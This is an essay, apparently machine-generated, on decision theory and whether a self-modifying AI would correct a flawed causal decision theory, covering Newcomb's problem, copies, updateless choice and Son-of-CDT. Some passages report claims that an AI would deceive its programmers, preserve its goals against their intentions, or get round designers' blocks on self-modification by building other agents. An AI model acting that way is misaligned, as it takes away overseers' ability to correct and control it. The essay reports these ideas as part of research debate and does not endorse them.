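# Whether a self-modifying AI would correct a flawed decision theory

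## What is a decision theory, and what does it mean for an AI to rewrite its own?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. An agent is anything that picks between actions, such as a person, a company or a piece of software. "A" decision theory is a particular rule that takes an agent's beliefs and preferences and returns an action.

In most everyday choices, the rival rules lead to the same action. They lead to different actions when someone has predicted what the agent will do, or when a copy of the agent faces the same choice elsewhere. People rarely face such situations. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) expect AI systems to face them often, because other parties can copy or inspect a program's source code or its weights (the numbers set during training).

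An AI that can reprogram itself could also replace the rule it uses to make decisions. Researchers disagree about whether it would replace a bad rule with a good one, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing something about the rules.

### Three readings of "if"

The theories in dispute all tell an agent to maximise expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. To get the expected utility of an act *a*, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome *o* by the probability of that outcome if the agent performs the act, and adds up the results:

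EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o)

Decision theories disagree about how to interpret the word "if" in this formula. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* shows why the formula needs the word. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study. His mistake is to treat his chance of passing as the same whether or not he studies, when studying would raise it. The theories all reject his reasoning, but they disagree about cases where an act is correlated with an outcome it does not cause.

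Evidential decision theory (EDT) reads "if" as ordinary conditional probability. The agent asks what it would expect on learning that it had chosen *a*, and picks the act that would be the best news. With E for expectation and *x* for whatever the agent has observed so far, the rule is to choose the *a* with the highest

E(U | act = a, observations = x)

Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act would bring about. The agent chooses the *a* with the highest

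E(U | do(act = a), observations = x)

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The agent's beliefs can be drawn as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. To evaluate an act, the agent cuts the arrows that lead into it, fixes the act, and recomputes only its direct and indirect effects.

The logical decision theories are a family whose members include Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, and the functional decision theory (FDT) that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, worked out at length. Their shared principle, according to the AI Alignment Forum's reference page *Newcomb's Problem*, is to decide as though one were choosing the logical output of one's decision algorithm. If F is the mathematical function that the agent's reasoning computes, the agent chooses the *a* with the highest

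E(U | do(F(x) = a))

Yudkowsky and Soares explain functional decision theory (FDT) with two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither influences the other. An agent that follows FDT thinks of its choice as the result of a computation, like that sum. When it imagines choosing differently, it imagines a different result wherever the same function is computed, including in the head of someone predicting its choice.

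A fixed function can logically return only one output, so supposing that it returns another is a contradiction. The rule's inventors acknowledge that they had no satisfactory formal account of how to reason from such contradictions. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical and point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved claims that may turn out to be impossible. MacDermott and colleagues are more concerned, writing that as of 2023 nobody could explain even in principle how an FDT agent would find out what it needs to know.

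### Newcomb's problem

The standard test case is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before the agent chooses, a predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if she expected one-boxing, or left the box empty if she expected two-boxing.

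| | She predicted one-boxing | She predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A causal decision theorist starts from some probability *p* that the opaque box is full. The choice doesn't change what is in the box, so *p* is the same for both acts. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × *p* and two-boxing is worth that plus $1,000, so two-boxing is worth more for every value of *p*. Philosophers call this a dominance argument because the lower row of the table pays more whichever column is true.

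Under EDT, the probability that the box is full is conditional on the agent's choice. If the agent one-boxes, the box is full with probability 0.99, so the expected payoff is $990,000. If it two-boxes, the box is full with probability 0.01, so the expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The agent therefore one-boxes.

An FDT agent calculates the same two figures differently. To predict the agent well, the predictor must in effect have worked out the agent's decision function. Setting that function's output to "one-box" therefore determines the act and, with 99% reliability, the prediction. The predictor can work through a causal decision theorist's reasoning just as easily, so people who reason that way nearly always find the opaque box empty and leave with $1,000.

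EDT and FDT come apart in a companion puzzle, the smoking lesion. Suppose that smoking does not cause cancer, but that a certain lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. Under EDT, on its usual formulation, the agent abstains, since lighting up would be bad news about the lesion. Under CDT it smokes. Under FDT it smokes too, because a lesion contains no model of the agent's reasoning, and a different output of that reasoning would leave the lesion where it was. (Some evidentialists, Ellery Eells among them, reply that an agent who knows its own desires learns nothing further about the lesion from its act. That would bring EDT into line with CDT here, and in Newcomb's problem as well.)

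### A Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

Copies of a program are common, though near-infallible predictors can seem contrived. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, consider a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic agents. Each knows that the other is identical, they cannot communicate, and each cares only about its own payoff.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
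|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Under CDT, the agent again assigns a fixed probability *p*, this time to the copy cooperating. Its expected payoff is 2*p* if it cooperates and 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1, if it defects. So it defects, as does the copy, and each gets 1. Under EDT, cooperating is conclusive evidence that the copy cooperates, so the agent compares 2 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and cooperates. An FDT agent makes the same comparison because a single function determines both moves, and that function cannot return "cooperate" in one place and "defect" in the other. The agent cooperates to get the higher payoff for itself, not out of altruism.

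The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two puzzles share a structure, with the copy's move corresponding to the opaque box's contents. Such cases are called Newcomb-like problems, which are choices where something else in the world depends on a prediction or a copy of the agent's decision.

The prediction need not be perfect. Soares and Fallenstein describe an AI in a Prisoner's Dilemma with its own programmers, who know its workings well enough to predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate. If the programmers cooperate exactly when they predict that the AI will, cooperating earns it 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 on average, and defecting earns it 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. With these payoffs, cooperating has the higher average at any accuracy above 75%. In Newcomb's problem, where the prize is a thousand times the sure sum, one-boxing has the higher average at any accuracy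 above 50.05%. The causal calculation is the same at every level of accuracy, because the AI's act does not cause the prediction.

### Rewriting the rule

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) observe in *Embedded Agency* that an agent inside the world is made of the same kind of parts as everything around it, so it can work on those parts, including its own code, as it would on any other object. They treat self-improvement as a form of delegation, in which an initial agent designs a more capable successor to pursue its goals. The initial agent decides what to build, but the successor is much more intelligent, so each has all the power in a different sense. The initial agent faces the same choice whether the successor runs on new hardware or replaces it on the same machine.

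The agent makes that choice with the decision theory it has at the time, so a CDT agent will choose the successor it expects to have the best causal consequences. Soares and Fallenstein return to the Prisoner's Dilemma and give the agent a chance to modify itself shortly before someone copies it. If it doesn't modify itself, it and its copy will both defect, and it will receive 1. If it first turns itself into a program that cooperates with its copy, the copy will run the same program, both will cooperate, and it will receive 2. Because the edit causes the copy to cooperate, the agent should, according to CDT, make the edit and stop following CDT.

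An edit of this kind is a precommitment, meaning that the agent binds its later choice in advance. Whether a causal decision theorist would make a precommitment depends on what it would cause, and therefore on when it takes effect. She would sign a binding promise to one-box if it took effect before the predictor made her prediction, because signing would cause the box to be full. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with a binding promise not to smoke in the lesion case, which she would refuse because signing wouldn't affect whether she has the lesion.

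An agent could also skip the signing and act as it would have wished to bind itself. This is updateless choice, which means following the policy that looked best before the agent's observations came in. A policy is a complete plan, with an act for each thing the agent might observe. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the idea with a card game. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his honest probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars.

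Say that Alice draws a low card. If she shows it, Bob will answer zero and she will lose nothing, so given what she has seen, she should show it. But Bob understands how Alice thinks. If she always shows low cards, he will infer a high card when she doesn't show it, and she will lose a dollar. That policy loses her 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob answers one half and she loses 25 cents every time. Before the draw, she would therefore want to commit to never showing it. An updateless Alice hides the low card even though she never made that commitment and hiding it costs her 25 cents.

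The same reasoning applies to a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, and the predictor supplies the million only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. Because the agent can already see whether the million is there, its choice gives it no further evidence about that, so EDT, like CDT, now recommends taking both boxes. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that agents of either kind would average $11,000, against $990,010 for an agent that had committed beforehand to leave the $1,000 whenever it saw the million. Both kinds would accept that commitment if offered it, while an updateless agent gets the larger sum without it.

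FDT, as MacDermott and colleagues define it, combines two separate ideas, updateless choice and the logical reading of "if". They also describe an updateless version of CDT, which lacks the logical reading. An agent using it one-boxes in both versions of Newcomb's problem, because its policy is among the causes of the prediction. It still defects against its copy, because neither copy's policy has a causal effect on the other's.

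| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Dilemma against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | two-box | two-box | defect |
| EDT | one-box | two-box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one-box | one-box | defect |
| FDT | one-box | one-box | cooperate |

Updatelessness makes sense only if the agent's earlier self could foresee every situation that might arise, but Demski and Garrabrant note that a realistic agent keeps thinking of possibilities its earlier self never considered.

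A decision theory is reflectively stable if an agent that used it to choose a decision theory would keep it. CDT is not reflectively stable, as the case of the agent awaiting its copy shows. The agent that a CDT agent would choose to become is nicknamed Son-of-CDT, and it differs from an FDT agent.

### Whether CDT is flawed

Whether CDT is flawed is disputed. Soares and Fallenstein think it is, but they describe it as the modern academic standard and say it is used under other names in statistics, economics and game theory. Most specialists in decision theory favour taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as CDT recommends.

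Causal decision theorists know that one-boxers end up richer. They usually answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, that Newcomb's problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality. However good the predictor, an agent who leaves the $1,000 behind would have done better by taking it. They can add that acts and dispositions should be evaluated separately, so it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor makes its prediction, and still irrational to one-box once the money is in place.

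Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a problem can be rigged in favour of any rule. A predictor might pay only agents who always pick the action that comes first in the alphabet, but that would be no reason to adopt alphabetical decision theory. They argue that Newcomb's predictor is different because she responds only to what the agent will do, not to how the agent decides, so anyone who predictably leaves the $1,000 can get the million. They therefore judge decision theories by their payoffs in this problem, and hold that a theory of rational choice fails if it leaves its followers predictably poorer.

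A committed causal decision theorist does not judge the theory by the payoffs. She can accept every figure in the tables above, and agree that an AI expecting to meet a predictor should rewrite itself before the predictor makes its prediction, but still hold that an AI that failed to do so would not be wrong to take both boxes.

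## Why might decision theory have to be settled before superintelligence is built?

A superintelligence is an AI that is smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. People may never have to design one directly, because they could build a less capable AI that improves itself until it becomes one. The mathematician I. J. Good described this process in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion". Researchers call the AI that starts it a seed AI.

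A seed AI would have many faults, and its programmers would not find all of them. The AI would presumably fix most of them itself. If it recognised images badly, for instance, replacing that part of its code would make it better at almost any task. It may fix a bad decision theory in the same way, but it might also still have it when it became superintelligent, and people could no longer do much about it then.

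### The argument for settling it first

The case for working out decision theory before anyone builds superintelligence has five premises:

1. The first AI able to rewrite itself may start with a flawed decision theory.
2. It will use that theory to judge possible replacements.
3. An AI that judges in this way will make some improvements, but will stop before it reaches a good theory.
4. What remains of the flaw will be very costly, or the AI will do something irreversible before it corrects itself.
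5. People could do better by working out the theory in advance.

The argument depends on all five claims. The first is only that the AI "may" start with a flawed theory, so together they can establish at most a risk.

Much of the case for settling decision theory first comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, formerly called the Singularity Institute. Its research agenda, Soares and Fallenstein's *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), lists decision theory among six topics to study in advance. Soares and Fallenstein thought that causal reasoning, though unsatisfactory, might be good enough for building a smarter-than-human system, so ordinary progress in AI might never force anyone to find a better theory. The resulting AI could regularly act in undesirable ways even with the right goals, though Soares and Fallenstein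 do not estimate how much harm this would do.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that an AI cannot vet a smarter successor by working out what the successor would do in every situation, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. It has to judge the design by more abstract reasoning. They conclude that if an AI becomes superintelligent by rewriting itself, its effect on the world depends entirely on how correctly the original AI reasoned about the changes.

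### Why not leave it to the AI?

Soares and Fallenstein expected machines to do much of the research on the way to superintelligence, so they had to explain why people should do this part themselves. Their first argument is that an AI has reason to improve its computer vision, because seeing more clearly helps with nearly any goal, but may have no such reason to become corrigible, which means willing to let people correct it or shut it down. People could not safely leave the design of a corrigible AI to a machine that gains by deceiving its programmers.

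On incentives alone, decision theory looks more like vision, because an AI that decides badly achieves less and so has reason to improve. Soares and Fallenstein consider having programmers build an AI that makes "good enough" decisions, confine it to areas where they trust those decisions, and let it develop a better decision theory, perhaps by working out how people would have wanted it to decide. They reject the idea because they think people do not yet know enough to specify the task.

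They compare the task with one in probability. Bayes' rule specifies how much new evidence should change one's confidence in a claim. Someone who knows the rule can ask a machine for better approximations to it and check the results. A person who didn't know any probability theory could only ask for good ways of changing one's mind, and would struggle to tell whether the machine had found any.

Even the basic terms of decision theory were unclear. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an agent to recognise that its copies will choose as it does, but they could not say exactly what counts as a copy. Hard cases include a program that runs the same algorithm in a different programming language and one that makes the same choice only 98% of the time.

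Soares and Fallenstein also draw on the history of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because no move follows with necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches through every possible sequence of moves. No real program can search them all, but programmers who know the ideal can say what their shortcuts are meant to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein admit that in many fields people built things first and understood them later, but they think this order is too dangerous when mistakes could cost lives.

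These comparisons show why it is hard to give an AI the task of improving decision theory, but they show less about an AI that improves its own decision theory unasked because it wants to achieve more. A later version of the agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, contains a more useful example. It notes that a capable automated engineer could make progress on computer vision even if its own sight was poor at first. The engineer could still find out that a robot with new cameras bumps into fewer things.

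A flawed decision theory is harder for an AI to detect because the AI uses that theory to judge which choice is better. A CDT agent that defects against its copy has made no mistake by its own calculation. But it does see a reason to rewrite itself *before* someone copies it, so the third premise allows for some improvement.

The agenda does not argue for that third premise. Yudkowsky has stated elsewhere that self-modification can have more than one stable endpoint, and that a CDT agent would become Son-of-CDT, not an FDT agent. He compares decision theories with goals, and thinks that becoming more capable would not necessarily give an AI the decision theory or the goals that people want it to have.

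Soares and Fallenstein accept that people may not find a fully satisfactory decision theory in time. They want people to at least understand the obstacles well enough to be highly confident that an AI could finish the theory.

### The reply

The opposing argument starts from an AI's incentive to improve itself. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that a sufficiently advanced AI with goals will tend to study and improve its own workings unless its designers explicitly counteract the tendency. A change to its code can affect everything it does afterwards, so even a small gain may be worth the effort.

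In the talk *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), Omohundro doubted that designers could prevent an AI from improving itself. He imagined an AI that feels nauseous whenever it changes its own source code. The AI would treat the nausea as a problem to solve. It could build other agents to run the improved code, or add a layer of software on top of its own and change only that layer. He called it hopeless to try to stop such systems from improving themselves, and thought people should instead make sure that they behave well.

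Eli Tyre raised a similar point about decision theory in particular. Wei Dai had described the Singularity Institute's early worry that an AI with the wrong theory might give in to threats from agents it has no causal contact with, fail to cooperate with other AIs, or lose commitment races, in which each agent gains by binding itself before it learns what the others have bound themselves to. Tyre found this a surprising reason to settle the theory first, because the institute had expected most parts of a seed AI to be flawed and the AI to examine and replace them. The institute's researchers had worked out by reasoning that some decision theories leave an agent open to exploitation, and Tyre asked why the AI would not work this out too, look for the best solution and adopt it.

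The institute formed its picture of a seed AI before deep learning succeeded. *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* notes that nothing in AI worked very well in 2003, so it was reasonable to guess that progress would require understanding intelligence. Someone with that understanding could build a small, clean program and let it take over the hard work of improving itself. The decision theory in such a program might well be a distinct piece of code that the AI could find and replace.

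Tyre's question can be turned into an argument with three premises, numbered here to follow the first five:

6. An AI that pursues goals will look for whatever makes it achieve less, and will fix it.
7. A flawed decision theory makes the AI achieve less, and an AI as capable as its designers can discover this as they did.
8. The AI can rewrite its decision theory as it can any other part of itself.

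If these are true, the AI will replace a flawed theory with a good one, and people need not find the good one first.

Premise 8 follows from the assumption that the AI can modify itself. Premise 7 is less secure, because an AI could know that agents with another theory end up richer and still see no reason to adopt that theory. Human causal decision theorists, for example, agree that one-boxers get the million and take both boxes anyway. An AI would behave like them if it used its current theory to choose its next one. It might not if it could set its current theory aside and ask, as a philosopher would, which theory is correct.

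Premise 6 has an exception too. Soares and Fallenstein cite the same Omohundro paper for the claim that agents will, by default, try to preserve their own preferences, even against their programmers' intentions. An agent that wants to make paperclips has little reason to become one that doesn't, since fewer paperclips would result. So an AI would tend to upgrade its tools but protect its goals. A decision theory is a tool in Tyre's question, but partly like a goal in Yudkowsky's comparison.

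### Trusting an agent's choice of successor

Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods of training AI from human feedback, gave a different reply, which does not require the AI to arrive at the theory that MIRI's researchers would have picked.

He was answering two complaints about "Son of X", the agent that an agent with decision theory X would turn itself into. The first is that Son of X is opaque, because designers would have to work out what X would become and then what that less familiar agent would do. The second is that Son of X is unmotivated, since anyone with a good reason to want it would probably call it something else.

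Christiano agreed that this makes Son of X unsatisfying to think about, but he did not see why it makes X a bad thing to build. If people trust X's decisions, he argued, they should trust its decision to replace itself. If they don't trust X's decisions, they are in trouble anyway. He saw no need to study X's decision to replace itself more closely than its other decisions.

Trust can be more selective than that. Someone might trust a CDT agent to run a power station, where nobody is trying to predict it, and still not trust it to design a successor that will bargain with other AIs. But Christiano's argument does mean that anyone who wants to delay building a CDT agent has to identify the decisions it would get wrong and show that those mistakes would do serious harm, which is the fourth premise of the original argument. Showing that Son-of-CDT is an odd design that nobody would have chosen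 directly is not enough.

Christiano expected using a poor decision theory to have some drawbacks in the short term, but he thought other problems in AI alignment (making AI systems do what people want) were far more pressing. One example was ensuring that an AI's search for solutions, and the general lessons it draws from data, serve people's aims even when data are limited. He thought failures there were much more likely to kill everyone by default. He also thought that both his own research plan and MIRI's needed solutions to these problems, that the problems looked fairly approachable, and that progress on decision theory would not make them much easier.

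He also thought there was a reasonably good chance that the issue would become obsolete as researchers learned to build AIs that carry out limited tasks or choose each act according to whether people would approve of it. He wanted anyone doing more work on decision theory to first spell out what such an AI would get wrong if it used CDT.

In *Indirect decision theory*, an essay on the website Arbital, Christiano sketched how a design based on approval might avoid the question. A standard design maximises the expected utility U of outcomes, so its designers have to choose a reading of "if". Christiano proposed to score acts directly:

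U′(a) = how good the designer would judge act *a* to be after an idealised process of reflection

The AI would pick the act with the highest expected U′, interpreting "if" the way its designer would after reflection. Until the AI knew what the designer would conclude, it would take its uncertainty into account.

Christiano was unsure whether this would work inside a real AI, which might need to be organised around maximising U over outcomes. He called this the best reason to study decision theory now, but thought the case for it was weaker than people often assumed. His proposal is close to the one Soares and Fallenstein had rejected. He and they disagree about how much people must understand before they can safely leave the question to an AI.

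### Whether people would do better

Some people also doubt the fifth premise, that people could do better in advance. In *Some of Eliezer's founder effects on the AI alignment/x-safety field*, Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, lists several beliefs that he thinks Yudkowsky passed on to the field, to its detriment. One is that academic philosophers are bad at their jobs but philosophical problems are not that hard, so alignment researchers can solve all the necessary ones while they build a safe AI. Dai admits he did not argue against these beliefs hard enough, partly because the field's early outlook had made his ideas about decision theory seem central.

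If people cannot solve decision theory, handing the problem to an AI may not help. A commenter under *On the purposes of decision theory research* pointed out that people would then need a safe AI to help them solve decision theory, but could not make the AI safe without solving decision theory first. Someone replied that the only clear way out was a worldwide agreement not to build advanced AI until researchers had exhaustively studied its safety, but did not expect that to happen.

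### What MIRI's researchers were trying to do

The five-premise argument may not have been MIRI's main reason for studying decision theory. Rob Bensinger, who worked there, wrote in a discussion under Buck Shlegeris's *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* (2019) that the main reason had never been a fear that people would mistakenly believe in CDT and build it into an AI. He said MIRI's researchers did not mind if an AI came to reason correctly by accident, so long as it ended up safe and people could still see the properties that its safety depended on.

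According to Bensinger, their concern was that CDT and EDT both recommend strange and inconsistent behaviour. They took this as a sign that people misunderstand something basic about decisions, and hoped that clearing up the confusion would help explain how goal-directed systems work in general. Elsewhere he compared decision theory to probability theory. Building an advanced AI will probably not look like doing probability theory, but the builders will still be making something that reasons about probabilities. If they understand that kind of reasoning, they can rely less on brute force and trial and error.

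If Bensinger is right, the research could be worth doing even if every self-modifying AI would correct its own decision theory. But the 2014 agenda warned that people might build a smarter-than-human AI on causal reasoning, and Yudkowsky said that self-improvement would not turn CDT into FDT. Checking his claim requires working out which successor a CDT agent would build if it could build any.

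## What would a causal decision theorist turn itself into?

An AI that takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem will rewrite itself to take only one, if it considers in advance that it might face the problem. Yudkowsky made this point in an early essay, *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. Causal decision theorists already accept that an agent benefits from committing to one box before the prediction, and an AI with free access to its own source code can do so easily. If it expects Newcomb-like problems but doesn't know their exact form, it has reason to adopt a disposition that generally does well in them.

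This only works if the AI rewrites itself before the predictor examines it. To show what happens otherwise, Soares and Fallenstein return to the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy and give the agent another chance to rewrite itself after the copying.

### Before and after the copying

Their case has four steps:

1. At *t* = 1, the agent can rewrite itself.
2. At *t* = 2, someone copies it.
3. At *t* = 3, the agent and the copy can each rewrite themselves.
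4. At *t* = 4, they play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma against each other.

The payoffs are the same as before. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

At *t* = 1 the agent has not yet been copied, so whatever it writes into its program will also be in the copy. As in the simpler case, CDT therefore recommends that the agent turn itself into a program that cooperates with its copy, which earns it 2 instead of 1.

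The edit has to cover more than the move at *t* = 4. Suppose the new program would cooperate, but still used CDT to decide whether to rewrite itself again. At *t* = 3 it would change itself back into a defector, the copy would do the same, and each would get 1. The agent therefore has to stop using CDT for decisions about its own code as well. (The players must also be unable to tell which of them is the original. Otherwise a selfish agent would write a program that defects in the original and cooperates in the copy, and collect 3.)

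Now suppose the agent missed its chance at *t* = 1 and still follows CDT at *t* = 3. The copy already exists and will decide for itself whether to rewrite its code. Let *q* be the agent's probability that the copy will turn itself into a cooperator. The agent can't change the copy's code by changing its own, so under CDT *q* is the same whatever the agent does. As in the simpler game, the agent expects 2*q* if it turns itself into a cooperator and 2*q* + 1 if it leaves itself alone and defects.

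| | Expected payoff at *t* = 1 | Expected payoff at *t* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite itself to cooperate | 2 | 2*q* |
| Keep following CDT | 1 | 2*q* + 1 |

At *t* = 3, keeping CDT is better by exactly 1 for every value of *q*. The copy reaches the same conclusion, so both defect and each gets 1. If both had made the edit, each would have got 2. Because they are identical, either both will make the edit or neither will, but this connection is logical rather than causal, so the calculation doesn't include it.

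### Why the recommendation changes

The agent wants the same thing at *t* = 3 as it did at *t* = 1, and the game has not changed. Soares and Fallenstein explain the reversal by distinguishing an agent's preferences from its "optimization target", which combines its preferences with its way of working out what would happen if it acted differently. A CDT agent imagines changing its present choice and traces the effects forward. At *t* = 1 the copy's program is one of those effects, but at *t* = 3 it is fixed, so the agent's optimization target has changed.

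Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* gives a more dramatic example. A CDT agent that knows Newcomb's predictor is coming might pay $100 to have an assistant stand nearby and threaten to shoot it unless it leaves the $1,000 behind. Once the boxes are in place, the agent gets an unexpected chance to send the assistant away. It will pay another $100 to do so, even if it believes the predictor foresaw this and left the opaque box empty.

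A CDT agent can see such a reversal coming. By its present calculation, its later self will make worse choices, so CDT recommends taking control away from the later self. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that at any time *t*, CDT recommends following from then on whatever policy is best by causal counterfactuals drawn at *t*. (A causal counterfactual is an imagined alternative in which only the agent's choice and its effects are different.) In symbols, the agent chooses the policy π with the highest

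E(U | do(policy from *t* onwards = π), observations up to *t*)

Its successor then carries out π and does not recalculate when it sees something new. If a predictor examines the successor and then offers it two transparent boxes, the successor will leave the $1,000 behind even though it can see that the million is already there.

The successor uses everything the agent knew when it made the change. Alice's card game, in which Bob understands how she thinks, is an example. If Alice follows CDT and can rewrite herself before she draws, she will become someone who never shows her card, because that loses her 25 cents on average, while showing only low cards loses her 50. If she instead gets the chance just after drawing a low card, she will become someone who shows low cards, because she already knows that showing this one will cost her nothing.

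The result looks like the updateless CDT that MacDermott and colleagues describe, except that their version defects against a copy. An agent that rewrites itself at *t* = 1 chooses one policy that both players will later follow, so its successor cooperates.

### One rewrite and two predictors

The same reasoning gives a definite answer in Newcomb's problem. In Arbital's version, the agent gains the ability to rewrite itself at 7am. At 9am it plays Newcomb's problem once against each of two predictors, both right 99% of the time. One predictor scanned the agent at 6am and the other at 8am. The 6am predictor can work out from its scan that the agent will rewrite itself at 7am and what it will become, so both predictors are forecasting what the same 9am program will do.

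At 7am, the agent considers what to write for each game. In the game with the 8am scan, its edit will affect what the scan finds. It expects $990,000 if it writes "one-box" and $11,000 if it writes "two-box", so it writes "one-box".

The agent's edit cannot affect what the 6am scan found, so the agent gives the 6am predictor's box some fixed probability *p* of being full. Writing "one-box" is worth $1,000,000 × *p*, and writing "two-box" is worth $1,000 more, so the agent writes "two-box". The predictor has foreseen this and has almost certainly left the box empty.

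| Average winnings | Scanned at 6am | Scanned at 8am | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT agent that never rewrites itself | $11,000 | $11,000 | $22,000 |
| CDT agent that rewrites itself at 7am | $11,000 | $990,000 | $1,001,000 |
| FDT agent | $990,000 | $990,000 | $1,980,000 |

The agent gains $979,000 by rewriting itself, but an FDT agent would have won $979,000 more. At 7am the agent doesn't regret missing the extra money, because it calculates that turning itself into an FDT agent would leave it $1,000 worse off than the program it writes.

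So the fact that FDT agents win more would not by itself lead a CDT agent to choose an FDT successor. An outside observer who compared many agents would find that those with FDT successors end up richer. But much of that difference comes from what the 6am predictor had already foreseen, and a CDT agent doesn't count that part as an effect of its choice.

The successor can treat the two predictors differently only if it can tell them apart. Suppose it plays one game and doesn't know when the scan happened. Let *r* be the probability that the scan came after the rewrite. Compared with writing "two-box", writing "one-box" gains the agent $979,000 if the scan came after and costs it $1,000 if the scan came before. "One-box" is therefore better whenever *r* is above 1 in 980, or about 0.1%. A predictor who had scanned the agent at 6am would also foresee this choice and fill the box, so the agent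 would win more if it didn't know the time of the scan.

Arbital applies the same division to the Prisoner's Dilemma. The rewritten agent cooperates with a clone made after 7am and defects against one made before 7am. The earlier clone also rewrites itself into an identical program at 7am, but neither agent's rewrite causes the other's.

### Causes and clocks

The timing of the rewrite matters only as a proxy for whether the rewrite caused the other party to act as it did. Suppose a technician backs up the agent at 6am, the agent rewrites itself at 7am, and a predictor examines the backup at 8am. The predictor does all her work after the rewrite, but she would have found the same thing in the backup whatever the agent wrote, so the successor takes both boxes.

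Engineers on another planet might also independently build an identical agent at 8am. The two agents' choices would then be correlated, and the correlation would have arisen after 7am. The successor would still defect against the other agent, because the rewrite did not cause the correlation.

The successor might even treat two predictors differently when they make the same prediction at the same moment. If one predictor studies the rewritten code and the other infers the new code from a snapshot of the agent taken just before the rewrite, the successor one-boxes for the first and two-boxes for the second. Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes the successor as acting as if it controls only things that are both logically correlated with its actions and causally downstream of its creation.

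The entry calls the moment of creation "magic" and adds that any further agents in the line will have the same magic moment, because the successor does not choose its own successors by CDT. Suppose it designs a new agent at noon, and the new agent will meet the predictor who took the 8am scan. A CDT agent designing it at noon would make it two-box, since the scan is already in the past. But the successor follows the policy that looked best at 7am, which has the new agent one-box for this predictor and still two-box for the 6am predictor. The boundary stays at 7am however many times the agents redesign themselves.

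A CDT agent therefore has a reason to rewrite itself quickly. If it waited until noon, its boundary would fall at noon, and it would two-box for the 8am predictor as well. According to Arbital's summary, the programmer's objection to CDT is that no sufficiently advanced AI would use it for longer than 500 milliseconds.

### If the predictor runs a simulation

The boundary is harder to place when a predictor simulates the agent. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that simulation is the only way to predict a person's choice almost perfectly. On a functionalist view of consciousness, which defines a mind by what it does rather than what it is made of, the simulation would be conscious too. Someone choosing whether to take one box or both could not tell whether she was the real participant or the simulated one. If she was the simulated one, her choice would cause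 the predictor to fill the opaque box or leave it empty, so Neal concludes that CDT itself recommends one-boxing.

This would also apply to the AI at 7am if the 6am predictor made her forecast by running its code. Suppose the agent deciding what to become cares how much the real agent wins, and let *s* be the probability that it is the simulated one. Writing "one-box" gains $1,000,000 if it is the simulation and loses $1,000 if it is not, so CDT recommends "one-box" whenever *s* is above 1 in 1,001. With one simulation and one real agent, *s* might be about a half, and the agent would then one-box for the 6am predictor without giving up CDT.

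Simulation does not remove the boundary everywhere. Neal holds that a predictor could be accurate enough to create a Newcomb problem by using statistical patterns in how people choose, without simulating anyone, and that taking both boxes is then correct. Simulation also does not help at *t* = 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The agent may not know whether it is the original or the copy, but it knows that its edit will not change the other player's code.

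In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024), Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer study how far this approach can go. They look for conditions under which CDT, combined with suitable beliefs about which instance of itself the agent might be, matches the policy that would have been best in advance. They consider one proposal that an agent should think it might be the prediction even when nobody has simulated it. An agent with such beliefs would have less to correct. But the improvement would come from the beliefs rather than from CDT, and someone would have to explain why a CDT agent should hold them about a predictor who only used statistics.

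### Two definitions of Son-of-CDT

Researchers use the name Son-of-CDT in two ways. Arbital defines it as the algorithm that CDT modifies itself into, then describes its behavior as "LDT about correlations formed after 7am, CDT about correlations formed before 7am", where LDT stands for logical decision theory. This description fits the examples above if "after 7am" is read causally, as "because of the rewrite".

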